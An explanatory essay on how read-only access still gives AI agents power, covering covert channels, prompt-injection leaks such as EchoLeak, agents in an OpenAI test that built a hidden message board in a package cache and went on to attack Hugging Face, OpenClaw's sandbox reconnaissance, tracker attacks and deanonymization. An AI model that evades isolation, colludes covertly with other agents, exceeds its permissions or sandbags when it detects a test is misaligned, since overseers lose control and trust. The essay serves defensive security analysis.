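# How read-only access can give an AI agent power

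## What read-only access permits

Read-only access is permission to view data or the state of a computer system without permission to change it. Companies give it to auditors, contractors and monitoring software, and now to AI agents too, usually on the reasoning that a program that cannot change anything cannot do much harm. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database or slipping a flaw into a product, but what the agent learns still affects what it can bring about afterwards, on its own or through the people who rely on it. Computer scientists were already distinguishing the risks of reading data from the risks of changing it in the 1970s, for machines that many people shared, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI agents.

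### An agent with a folder to read and a report to write

Suppose a software company asks an AI agent to review its code and internal documents. The agent may read every file in the company's shared folder, including source code, design notes, meeting minutes and configuration files that nobody has opened in years. It may write one new file, a report on what it found, which the company's engineers will read to decide what to fix. It may not edit the code, send messages or touch the live systems.

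*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent as a language model with a set of tools and a memory. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that opens a file or searches a folder. When the user sends a request, the model answers with a tool call, ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model reads the result and picks its next call. This repeats until the model makes no more calls. Because the model itself only produces text and needs a tool to do anything to a file, the company can restrict the agent by restricting its tools, without understanding how the model makes its choices.

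The company would probably also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple hardware version. Each running program gets two numbers that set the lowest memory address it may use and how far beyond that address it may go. A circuit checks every memory reference against these numbers and blocks any outside the range. The program cannot widen its own range, because only a supervisor program may load new numbers. Modern sandboxes are far more elaborate, but they also work by checking requests at a boundary. They don't restrict the agent's use of what is already inside that boundary, which in the example includes the whole shared folder.

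Then there are credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a guard at a door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The agent has a credential of its own, which opens the folder for reading. It may come across other people's as well, since a password in an old configuration file is just more text as far as the file system is concerned. (Some of these are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them.)

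### Secrecy and integrity

Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of violation: unauthorized reading of information (a failure of secrecy), unauthorized changes to it (a failure of integrity), and denial of use. They point out that an intruder can alter information without ever seeing it. An intruder can also read information without altering it, and computers make this easier. Landwehr (1981) observes in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that copying a paper document means taking the original out of the safe, whereas on most computer systems a user can copy a file quickly and leave no sign.

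So a system can be strong on one side and weak on the other, and a designer needs rules for both. The best-known rules for secrecy come from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed them at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. Their setting was military classification, where information is unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and each person or program has a clearance on the same scale. Write L(x) for the secrecy level of x. Then:

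- a program p may read a file f only if L(f) ≤ L(p), which people shorten to "no read up";
- a program p may write to a file f only if L(p) ≤ L(f), or "no write down".

The first rule is what anyone would expect from a clearance system. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains the need for the second. A program that can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy secrets into the unclassified file. That file's label would then be wrong, and the system would give the secrets to anyone cleared for unclassified material. The system must therefore forbid this combination of access. With both rules in force, information that passes from file A through program p to file B satisfies L(A) ≤ L(p) ≤ L(B), where L is the security level. The information never moves to a lower level, however many programs it passes through.

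These rules don't protect integrity. They let a program with no clearance write into a top-secret file, because writing upward leaks nothing, even though it could ruin the file. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977), also written at MITRE, addresses this gap. Its example is a database of roads between the American states. Nearly everyone should be able to read it, because many harmless programs use it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single secrecy level gives both results. Biba therefore gave every program and file a second label, an integrity level, which records how far people can trust it and how much damage its corruption would do. The rules for this label reverse the secrecy rules, which is why Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, calls the strict version the dual of Bell–LaPadula.

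| | A program may read | A program may write to |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | files at or below its own level | files at or above its own level |
| Biba, strict version (integrity) | files at or above its own level | files at or below its own level |

The surprising entry in Biba's row is the rule on reading. Reading can endanger integrity because a program that takes in unreliable data may pass the errors on to files that people trust. Biba also considered gentler policies. Under one, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read, and it can no longer write to anything above that level. Under another, the program may read anything and keep its level, but it must check what it reads. Perhaps without noticing, the company in the example has chosen something close to this last policy by letting the agent read everything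 and trusting the model to weigh it sensibly.

Read-only access stops an agent from writing to the files in a folder, so it protects their integrity against anything the agent might do to them directly. It sets no condition on secrecy, because it doesn't take into account the secrecy levels of the agent and each file, which determine whether the agent should see that file. Biba himself presents read-only access as an integrity measure. In his example, the owner of a database lets a colleague read it but not change it, because the owner does not trust the colleague to make only proper changes. *Integrity*, Purdue University's lecture notes on Biba's model, adds that a program can introduce bad data without reading anything but must read a secret before it can leak it. Read-only access therefore still gives an agent the permission it needs to leak secrets.

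The agent in the example also writes a report, and both sets of rules apply to it. Suppose the most sensitive file the agent reads describes unannounced layoffs, and the least reliable is a page of suggestions that anyone on the internet could have edited. The secrecy rules require the report to be at least as restricted as the layoff file. Under Biba's strict rules, nobody should trust the report more than the page of suggestions. The company will almost certainly follow neither set of rules and will instead send the report to the engineering team and treat it as a careful review, because a report that few people could see and nobody could trust would be no use to it.

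Bell foresaw part of this difficulty and exempted "trusted" programs from the rule against writing down, provided they were shown not to mix information of different levels. That is hard to demonstrate for a language model whose task is to read many documents and combine them into one.

The company also cannot take back what the agent has read. Withdrawing permission only stops further reading. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss "putting strings on information", which means controlling what a recipient does with information after getting it. For example, a taxpayer may want to stop a tax adviser from passing income figures to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Saltzer and Schroeder found such mechanisms rare in the computers of their day, and incomplete where they existed.

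### Permission and authority

The distinction between permission and authority, associated with the computer scientist Mark Miller, describes what follows from seeing a file better than secrecy levels do. Secrecy levels govern who may see the file. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's permission as what it may do to the objects it can access directly, and its authority as all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

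Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between permission and authority with a file that Alice may read and Bob may not. Alice is also allowed to talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission, and neither has broken a rule. Bob's authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions and partly from Alice's behaviour, so anyone who inspected only the permissions would miss it. Miller and Shapiro use this point to criticize an earlier proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised file, because the list would leave out anyone who got access through somebody else. In the company's case, a list of who may open the layoff file would leave out every engineer who reads about the layoffs in the agent's report.

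The agent isn't permitted to edit the code, but the engineers who read its report are. If they do what it recommends, the agent has some authority over the code. Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways to set an upper limit on that kind of authority. The first looks only at permissions and assumes that everyone might do anything their permissions allow. It is safe but crude, because it can show only that an effect is impossible or that it might be possible. By this method, the agent might be able to bring about any change that any reader of the report can make. The second way gives a tighter limit by taking into account how some of the parties actually behave. If the engineers check every recommendation against the code before acting, the agent's authority shrinks. It shrinks further if a simple program between the agent and the engineers passes on only a list of line numbers. Miller and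 Shapiro describe a similar device, a "data diode" that passes only whole numbers, and only in one direction. They leave aside covert channels, which are paths that two parties use to communicate although the system was not designed to let them. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined permission and authority and set out how the different limits relate.

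Miller and Shapiro also note a limit on what permissions can govern. In their model, access to a piece of data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", so a program that can work out a number has it, whether the number is 3 or someone's private key. This is harmless inside the model, because data there gives information and never access. But in a real system that accepts a key as proof of the right to act, a program that knows the key also gains the access it grants.

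### Least privilege

The usual advice for limiting what a program can do is to follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder, who include it among their eight design principles, argue that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone has misused a privilege. They count the military "need to know" rule as an example, so the principle covered reading as well as writing from the start.

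Miller and Shapiro find the principle ambiguous because it could mean least permission or least authority, which they consider enormously different. They compare two ways of having a program copy a file. In the first, the user gives the program the names of two files, so the program must be able to open any file the user might name, which means every file the user owns. In the second, the user's own software opens the two files and passes them to the program. Both programs produce the same copy, but the second needs access to only those two files.

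A company could treat its reviewing agent the second way and give it only the files that the review requires, but nobody knows which files those are until someone has done the review. A fault in the login code may make sense only in light of a design note from three years ago. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by an agent as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, but they concede that this set is often unknown in advance. So the company grants access to the whole folder, which creates what Landwehr calls the browsing problem, in which a user quietly examines everything that the access rules permit. Browsing files is much easier to hide than leafing through every document in a safe, but the agent doesn't need to hide it, because its assignment is to go through everything.

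Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation is stricter than the company's permissions in one respect. An agent that opened a salary file irrelevant to the review would be escalating, even though the folder's settings allowed it. But the definition covers only tool calls and messages to other agents, so it excludes the model's final reply to the user and anything the model concludes from files it had good reason to open. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, which is reasonable in a study of attacks but leaves out agents that seek out information on their own initiative.

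Two companies could give the same agent the same permission to read a folder of code and write one report. At the first, the folder contains nothing confidential, and an engineer checks each finding before anyone acts on it. At the second, a configuration file in the folder contains a working password for the customer database, and a script applies the report's recommendations overnight without human review. The agent has little authority at the first company, but at the second it may be able to get into the customer database and change any line of the code.

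Calling an agent read-only therefore leaves three important questions open. What can it learn from the folder, including things that no single file states? What can it do with that knowledge, given that some systems accept credentials and some people act on reports? If it can do a good deal, does an agent that isn't allowed to change anything directly still have the kind of power that worries people who write about power-seeking AI, which is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals?

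## When reading also acts

Reading has side effects on a real computer, though people who argue for read-only access usually assume that it changes nothing. Every read is a request to another program, which has to do work to answer it. That work takes time, may keep other programs from using a file, and often leaves a record. Anyone who can observe these effects can learn from them, so a program can control what an observer learns by choosing which reads to make.

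### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. Even if the customer stops the program from opening any other files, it can still give wrong answers or leak the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson's confinement problem is how to prevent leaks by ensuring that a program can pass information only to the customer who called it.

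Some of the leaks he lists are obvious. The program could save the data in a file for the program's owner, send a message, or hide a few figures in the bill. Another leak works even if the program is "merely allowed to read files". Many systems prevent anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading, so the owner can tell whether the program is reading a file by trying to write to it. The program can then spell out whatever it has read by opening and closing files in an agreed pattern, with busy standing for 1 and free for 0, without altering any file.

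That leak also gets around Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, which allow a program with a secret clearance to read an unclassified file. If an unclassified program can tell that the file is locked, it receives information from the secret program, although neither has read a file above its clearance or written to one below it. The rules don't prevent this because they govern the contents of files, not their locks.

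Lampson also describes a program that varies how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. Other activity on the machine makes this signal noisy, but Lampson points out that codes from information theory can still get a message through reliably, however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero. If the receiver misreads 45% of the signals, Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of such a channel, 1 − H(0.45), where H measures uncertainty in bits, gives about 0.007 bits per signal. At 1,000 signals a second, a 256-bit key would take about 36 seconds.

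Lampson reserved the name "covert channel" for paths like this one, which nobody intended to carry information. Computer scientists now use the term more broadly, to include the busy file as well. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such a channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A file lock, for instance, is meant to stop programs from reading half-finished changes. An engineer who looks only for malfunctions will therefore miss the channel.

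Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be the surest remedy, but Lampson rejects this as impractical because even opening a file involves a call to the operating system. For the busy file, he would give the reader a private copy as soon as somebody else tries to write, so the writer never finds out about the reader. For bills and machine load, he proposes "masking", in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to make its behaviour match what the customer specified. Because this can be expensive, a customer might prefer to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate. All of these remedies require someone to find the channel first, and Lampson doubts that there is any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

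### A message board in a package cache

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents could install software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. The server cached what they fetched to speed up later requests, and many agents shared this cache.

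The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents that looked for a way around their task had usually been given an impossible task. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

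The package server was one of the few things outside the sandbox that these agents could reach, and its cache showed them what other agents had been fetching. One agent noted in its reasoning that it could see other users' requests there and that this was important. Ordinary package requests were enough to reveal that the other agents existed, even if they hadn't sent any messages yet.

By the afternoon of July 8, some agents were using these traces to communicate. On the earliest message board METR knows of from these runs, agents requested discussion pages with made-up names, and the server stored the names where others could read them. This is close to Lampson's busy file, since the read request itself carried the message.

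About five hours later, another agent started the board that most of them went on to use. Agents posted by creating directories in the cache, using the directory names as messages. Creating a directory is a kind of writing, so this board is not a pure case of reading. But the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and METR's understanding is that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. The agents' authority therefore went beyond their permissions, since being allowed to install packages also let them talk to each other.

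In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. The agents had split each of the roughly 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of directory names. The board was fast enough for agents to share tools and long research notes, whereas Lampson had expected the machine-load channel to be slow, perhaps very slow. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

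In Lampson's example, the program and its owner have to agree on a code beforehand, but newcomers among these agents often understood terse messages at once without having agreed on one. METR suggests that the agents may have shared enough context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. OpenAI also found earlier signs of the habit in training. Agents had left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test some system, and agents that came across these notes sometimes inferred that others were present. In one training run that OpenAI studied, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

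OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. Since May, agents had been leaving each other notes in files on the package server, using login details OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw. Other agents did exploit flaws in the server, and after an outage in early July OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new workloads and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It also switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and a day later agents were communicating through names instead of files. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. A separate cache for each agent, the equivalent of Lampson's private copy, would have closed this particular channel.

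The investigation had some important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of what the agents in the incident were trying to do, because the counts come from a copy of the cache itself. OpenAI estimates that this copy holds at least 95% of what those agents sent each other through Artifactory, and some also communicated elsewhere.

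### How fetching a page sends data out

The agents could see each other's requests because they shared a server. When an agent reads a page on the open web, its request goes to someone else's machine. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address it wants, and that websites commonly log these addresses. An address can include almost any text, so if an agent loads a page whose address contains a customer's name, the site's owner can read the name in the log. The user may never notice, since the request could happen in the background while an image loads.

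An agent might make such a request because somebody has tricked it. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in a document or web page they are reading. Attackers exploit this by planting text for a model to find, which is called prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it has three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. The first two are forms of reading, and the third often is too, because any tool that can request a web page or load an image can also send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

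Willison's three conditions describe data theft by an outsider. An agent that decided on its own to send data somewhere would need only access to the data and a way to send it, so filtering hostile text would not stop the agent.

One of the best-documented cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Copilot could not send emails on its own, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts how researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get internal data out of it by sending the employee a single email. The data left when the employee's software automatically fetched an image for Copilot's answer, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft said there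 was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw, fixed by OpenAI in August 2025, that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers discovered both flaws and neither has any known victims, so they show that such leaks are possible but are little evidence of how often they happen. In EchoLeak, Copilot only had to write an answer, and the software that displayed the answer made the network request, so a check of an agent's network access should include the software that displays its output.

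OpenAI's defence is to let an agent fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is already in a separate index of the public web, built without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning first. In another post, OpenAI describes showing users the information that is about to be sent and asking them to confirm. It applies the same check to searches, since a search query also goes to someone else. This confirmation step resembles Lampson's masking, in which the customer decides what enters the channel.

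Willison is scornful of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. OpenAI's check has an advantage over these products because it restricts what data can leave even when the model has been completely fooled. But OpenAI intends the check only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself, and it doesn't make the page at that address trustworthy.

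### A read permission that could run commands

A permission labelled as read-only sometimes allows much more than reading. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines, with each program in its own container. Monitoring tools need to read measurements from these machines, such as how busy each one is, so administrators routinely gave the tools read access to a resource called nodes/proxy. In early 2026, security researchers showed that a tool could use this access alone to run commands in any container on the machines it could reach.

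The maintainers confirmed the finding in an announcement, Kubernetes (2026). One broad permission covered both reading measurements and running commands. The system decided whether a request was a read by the form in which it arrived, without checking what it would do. An administrator could have given an AI agent this permission so that it could monitor some servers, and described it in good faith as read-only. The agent could then have changed almost anything running on those servers.

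The maintainers wrote that people in the community had understood the danger of the broad permission for years. They responded by adding narrower permissions that let a tool read measurements without being able to run commands. These became a standard part of Kubernetes in version 1.36, in April 2026. The maintainers kept the old permission so that existing tools would not break, though they may eventually deprecate it for monitoring. They say the default settings of dozens of widely used installation packages carry the risk. A company that installs the new version therefore stays exposed until someone also replaces the old permission in each of its tools.

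### Four grades of access

Asking what an agent reads from, who can observe it reading, and what it can send back is more useful than asking whether its access is read-only. The most restrictive arrangement is a sealed copy, in which someone copies the data before the agent starts and puts it on an isolated machine that nobody else is using. This extends Lampson's private copy to everything the agent can see. If the agent can only choose its answers from a fixed list, each answer can leak very little, such as 3 bits for a choice among eight verdicts. But verdicts on 1,000 files carry 3,000 bits, enough for eleven 256-bit keys, so a limit on leakage has to cover the agent's total output.

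An agent that is allowed to write a report can include anything it has read. The software company's reviewing agent would be in this position if it worked from a sealed copy of the shared folder. If it opened the original folder while other people and programs were using it, it would have live access inside one system, which is roughly what OpenAI intended for its test agents. Copilot had network access in practice, because the software around it fetched images from outside.

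Developers can also give agents saved copies of web pages instead of live access. Since the July incident, OpenAI has barred its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems, except through a service that supplies cached pages. It allows other research workloads to fetch live pages case by case.

An agent at any grade in the table can also use the routes in the rows above it, and the agents in the last two rows may write reports too.

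| Grade of access | Routes to influence that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Sealed copy, no free-form output | Decisions that people or programs base on the agent's answers; a small amount of data hidden in its choice of answers |
| Sealed copy, with a report | Persuading the people who read the report; passing them anything in the copy, including credentials |
| Live reads inside one system | Signals to other programs and agents through caches, busy files and machine load; use of credentials that the system accepts; permissions that allow more than their label suggests |
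| Live reads with network access | Sending data to outsiders in web requests; acting on instructions that outsiders have planted in pages; use of credentials for outside services |

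## Reconnaissance and inference from harmless facts

An agent can learn things that no file states, by exploring the system it runs on and by combining facts that nobody thought worth hiding. It can then use this information or pass it on to others. Companies can miss this because they tend to consider access one file at a time, asking whether the agent should see the payroll or the customer list.

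### Looking around and doing the job

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a system, its defences or its people to decide what to do next. Intruders do it early, to find out which machines exist, who runs them and where they might get in. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which tests six AI agents on 205 cases, separates reconnaissance from the steps that follow. Two of its 13 attack categories cover gathering intelligence on a target and exploring an internal network. Stealing credentials, collecting sensitive files and sending data out each have a separate category.

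The same read can be reconnaissance or ordinary research, depending on the agent's purpose. Suppose the software company's reviewing agent opens a configuration file that lists the company's servers and the accounts that run them. The company's log will have the same entry whether the agent needs the file to trace a fault in login code that calls one of those servers or is looking for a server it could get into.

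So the difference depends on what the information is for and whether the task needs it, and these two tests can give different results. When a company hires someone to try to break into its network, reconnaissance is part of the task. An agent might also read a hundred irrelevant files out of thoroughness, with no plan to use them. That goes beyond what the task needs, but it isn't reconnaissance.

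Logs don't show an agent's purpose, so a company mostly has to judge whether the agent's task required what it read. A series of reads is better evidence than a single read, which is rarely conclusive. For example, an agent fixing a date format has no obvious reason to look up who administers the server, which programs are monitoring it and what other machines it can reach.

### What OpenClaw learned about its hosts

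The most informative public test of an agent's reconnaissance comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests agents in sandboxes. AISI wanted to know how well its own sandbox kept information from agents, and it published the results on April 20, 2026, in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

The agent AISI tested was OpenClaw, an open-source consumer product that was not built for espionage. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of how to find weaknesses in agents, describes it as a personal assistant that became very popular in early 2026. OpenClaw works through "skills", which are scripts with instructions in plain language. Anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub can publish a skill, and the agent can find and add new ones by itself.

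AISI prompted OpenClaw to use its tools to learn as much as it could about how and why AISI had deployed it. At the start, AISI blocked all outside network access except through internal proxies (programs that relay requests), which the agent needed to reach the language models it ran on.

OpenClaw found AISI's name in domain names in its network settings and in the certificates that online services use to prove their identity. It inferred an AISI employee's full name from a username in another network setting. It identified the cloud provider and the hardware from version numbers and hardware identifiers. Its own configuration files showed how AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models. A single request returned the names of over a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes), and the agent reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's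 research themes from those names.

Pignati (2026), in *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, gives a fuller account of what happened as AISI tightened the sandbox. Pignati writes for NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, and parts of the article are alarmist, but its account of the experiment agrees with AISI's and adds detail. There were three rounds:

- The agent began by reading its own files and settings, including references to the keys for the language models. AISI responded by placing a new proxy between the agent and the models. The proxy held the real keys, and the agent saw only dummy keys and generic names.
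- The agent then went around the proxy, connected directly to services outside the sandbox and read AISI's name in their certificates. AISI blocked direct connections.
- The agent could still send requests to the language models, and it used this permission to get the list of model names. AISI then limited it to requests that generate text.

Pignati's account stops there and reports no test of the last fix.

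All three sources existed for good reasons. Programs need certificates to check what they are connecting to, and people need a list of models to choose one. AISI had to find each source and decide that this agent could do without it. According to Pignati, the agent exploited no software flaw and never left its container. The keys it found were short-lived and gave little access, so for most of the experiment it gained knowledge but almost no new ability to change anything.

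The experiment measured the agent's ability to do reconnaissance, not its inclination to. AISI asked the agent to explore and prompted it again in each round, and an agent with some other task might never have looked. To measure inclination, AISI would have to give agents ordinary work in the same sandbox and count how often they went looking for AISI's name. The post also lists what the agent got right but leaves out how often it guessed wrong, which makes it hard to judge how far such an agent could rely on its own conclusions.

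AISI worries about two consequences. An agent could include what it has learned in its requests to the outside websites and tools that many of AISI's tests require. It may also behave differently once it realizes that it is being tested, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). AISI doesn't report that OpenClaw did this, but OpenClaw did conclude that it was being tested, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work. Removing more clues may not help, because an unusually empty environment also suggests a test.

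An agent can also do reconnaissance on people outside the organization. In another exercise, which AISI ran to test models' hacking abilities, an agent researched the maintainers of a piece of software.

### Adding up harmless facts

A stranger could have learned little from any one of the model names that OpenClaw read, but a thousand of them together showed what AISI had been working on and in what order. Combining individually harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion is called aggregation. Even if the software company locked the file about its layoffs, an agent could infer them from minutes in the shared folder that record a hiring freeze, a purchase order that cancels forty laptops, and a booking for forty short conversations in a small meeting room on the same day.

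Combining harmless facts can also reveal a private fact exactly. Suppose a company's database releases only salary totals for groups of employees. If the total is 500,000 for a group of ten and 445,000 for the same group without Maria, then Maria earns 55,000.

Ordinary permissions don't prevent this kind of inference, because the system checks each request separately and both requests are allowed. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) pointed out that even the sophisticated access controls of its day, which tracked where information had come from, had "no notion of a history of information already given out".

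A database can refuse to give totals for small groups, but groups of ten and nine might both be large enough to pass. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this failure is general. Its example is a database of twelve university employees, where Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The database answers questions only about groups of between two and ten people. (Without the upper limit, anyone could subtract the total for everyone except Dodd from the total for everyone.) The five women earn $90,000 in all, and the four who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

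This trick, which Denning and colleagues credit to earlier work by Jan Schlorer and Jacob Palme, requires a new pair of questions for each person. Their own contribution, the general tracker, works for everyone in the database. Let n be the number of records, and suppose that the database refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k. A general tracker is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. If q(X) is the total for group X, then the total for a group C that is too small to ask about is

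q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

Together, the last two terms count everyone in the database once. The first two do the same, except that they count the members of C twice, so the subtraction leaves the total for C. The database will answer all four questions, because adding a few people to a medium-sized group gives another medium-sized group. With T as the men, Dodd's salary is 119,000 + 90,000 − 104,000 − 90,000, which is again 15,000.

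The database's owner might respond by raising k. A general tracker can exist as long as k is at most a quarter of the records. Beyond that, Denning and colleagues describe a version with two overlapping groups that can work until k reaches a third. At that limit, the database refuses any question about less than a third or more than two-thirds of its records, which makes it nearly useless for statistics. Even stricter limits usually leave some way to single out particular people.

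Finding a tracker is easy too. Denning and colleagues cite Schlorer's result that often more than 99% of possible groups will work as trackers when every value in a category is equally common, so a questioner can find one by guessing. In a medical database, Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker for that patient within 1,024 questions. Asking that many questions would have taken a person about a week in 1979, but an AI agent could write a short script to do it.

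These attacks work because the questioner chooses which records go into each total and gets an exact answer. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the data behind them. The more promising remedies therefore make the answers less exact, by changing the data slightly, answering from a random sample or adding random errors. If the company's database added an error of up to 5,000 either way to each total, the total for ten people would be at most 1% off, but the estimate of Maria's salary could be anywhere from 45,000 to 65,000. The database must also give the same wrong answer whenever someone repeats a question, or the questioner could average out the errors.

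Errors also make the statistics less accurate for honest users. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases*, a later study of using such errors against trackers, therefore describes the administrator's job as giving as much legitimate access as possible while keeping the risk of disclosure acceptably low. Denning and colleagues had already concluded that no database can offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about any group a user chooses.

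### Putting names to anonymous writers

Trackers need structured data, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary prose. Someone who writes under a pseudonym may mention a city in one comment, a former employer in another and a dislike of some programming language in twenty more. A patient investigator could sometimes identify the writer from these details, but few people were worth the hours it took to identify them.

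Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this work. To check the model's answers without exposing people who wanted to stay hidden, they used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to name the person from the summary.

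The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67%. It named 25 wrongly and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of those 33, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They could check the names only by hand, so this result is less certain than the one for Hacker News.

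Web search made it hard to tell how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the search engine, so for larger tests the researchers replaced the open web with fixed pools of accounts. Software picked out the accounts most similar to a given profile, and a language model then chose the most likely match or declined to choose. The researchers could make the system more cautious by accepting only its most confident matches.

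| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Hacker News users by searching the web (338 users) | 67% | 90% |
| Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Matching people's posts in one Reddit film community to their posts in others (9,781 users) | 2.8% | 99% |
| Matching people's Reddit comments from before and after a gap of a year (5,000 users, pool of 10,000) | about 33% | 99% |

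In the LinkedIn test, a method adapted from older research on anonymous film ratings had a recall of 0.1% at the same precision. Picking the most similar account, without using a language model to compare the candidates, had a recall of 4.4%. Singling out one of 89,000 accounts takes only about 16 bits of information, and people who write about their work evidently often reveal that much.

The system did badly on the film test because it was given only opinions about films, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 48% for users with ten or more films in common but 3% for those with one, so people who say little are still fairly hard to find.

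As the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% for a million accounts, though that is well beyond the range of their data.

Lermen and colleagues don't think the models notice anything a skilled investigator would miss, but the models make the work cheaper. At $1 to $4 per account, an agent could try to identify the people behind 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000, which many companies and any government could afford. The agent needs no permission to change anything, and the steps are summarizing, searching and comparing, which people routinely ask language models to do. The researchers are pessimistic that AI companies could spot such a project from the individual requests. As with OpenClaw, though, they told the agent what to look for, so their results aren't evidence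 that an agent would try to identify people unprompted.

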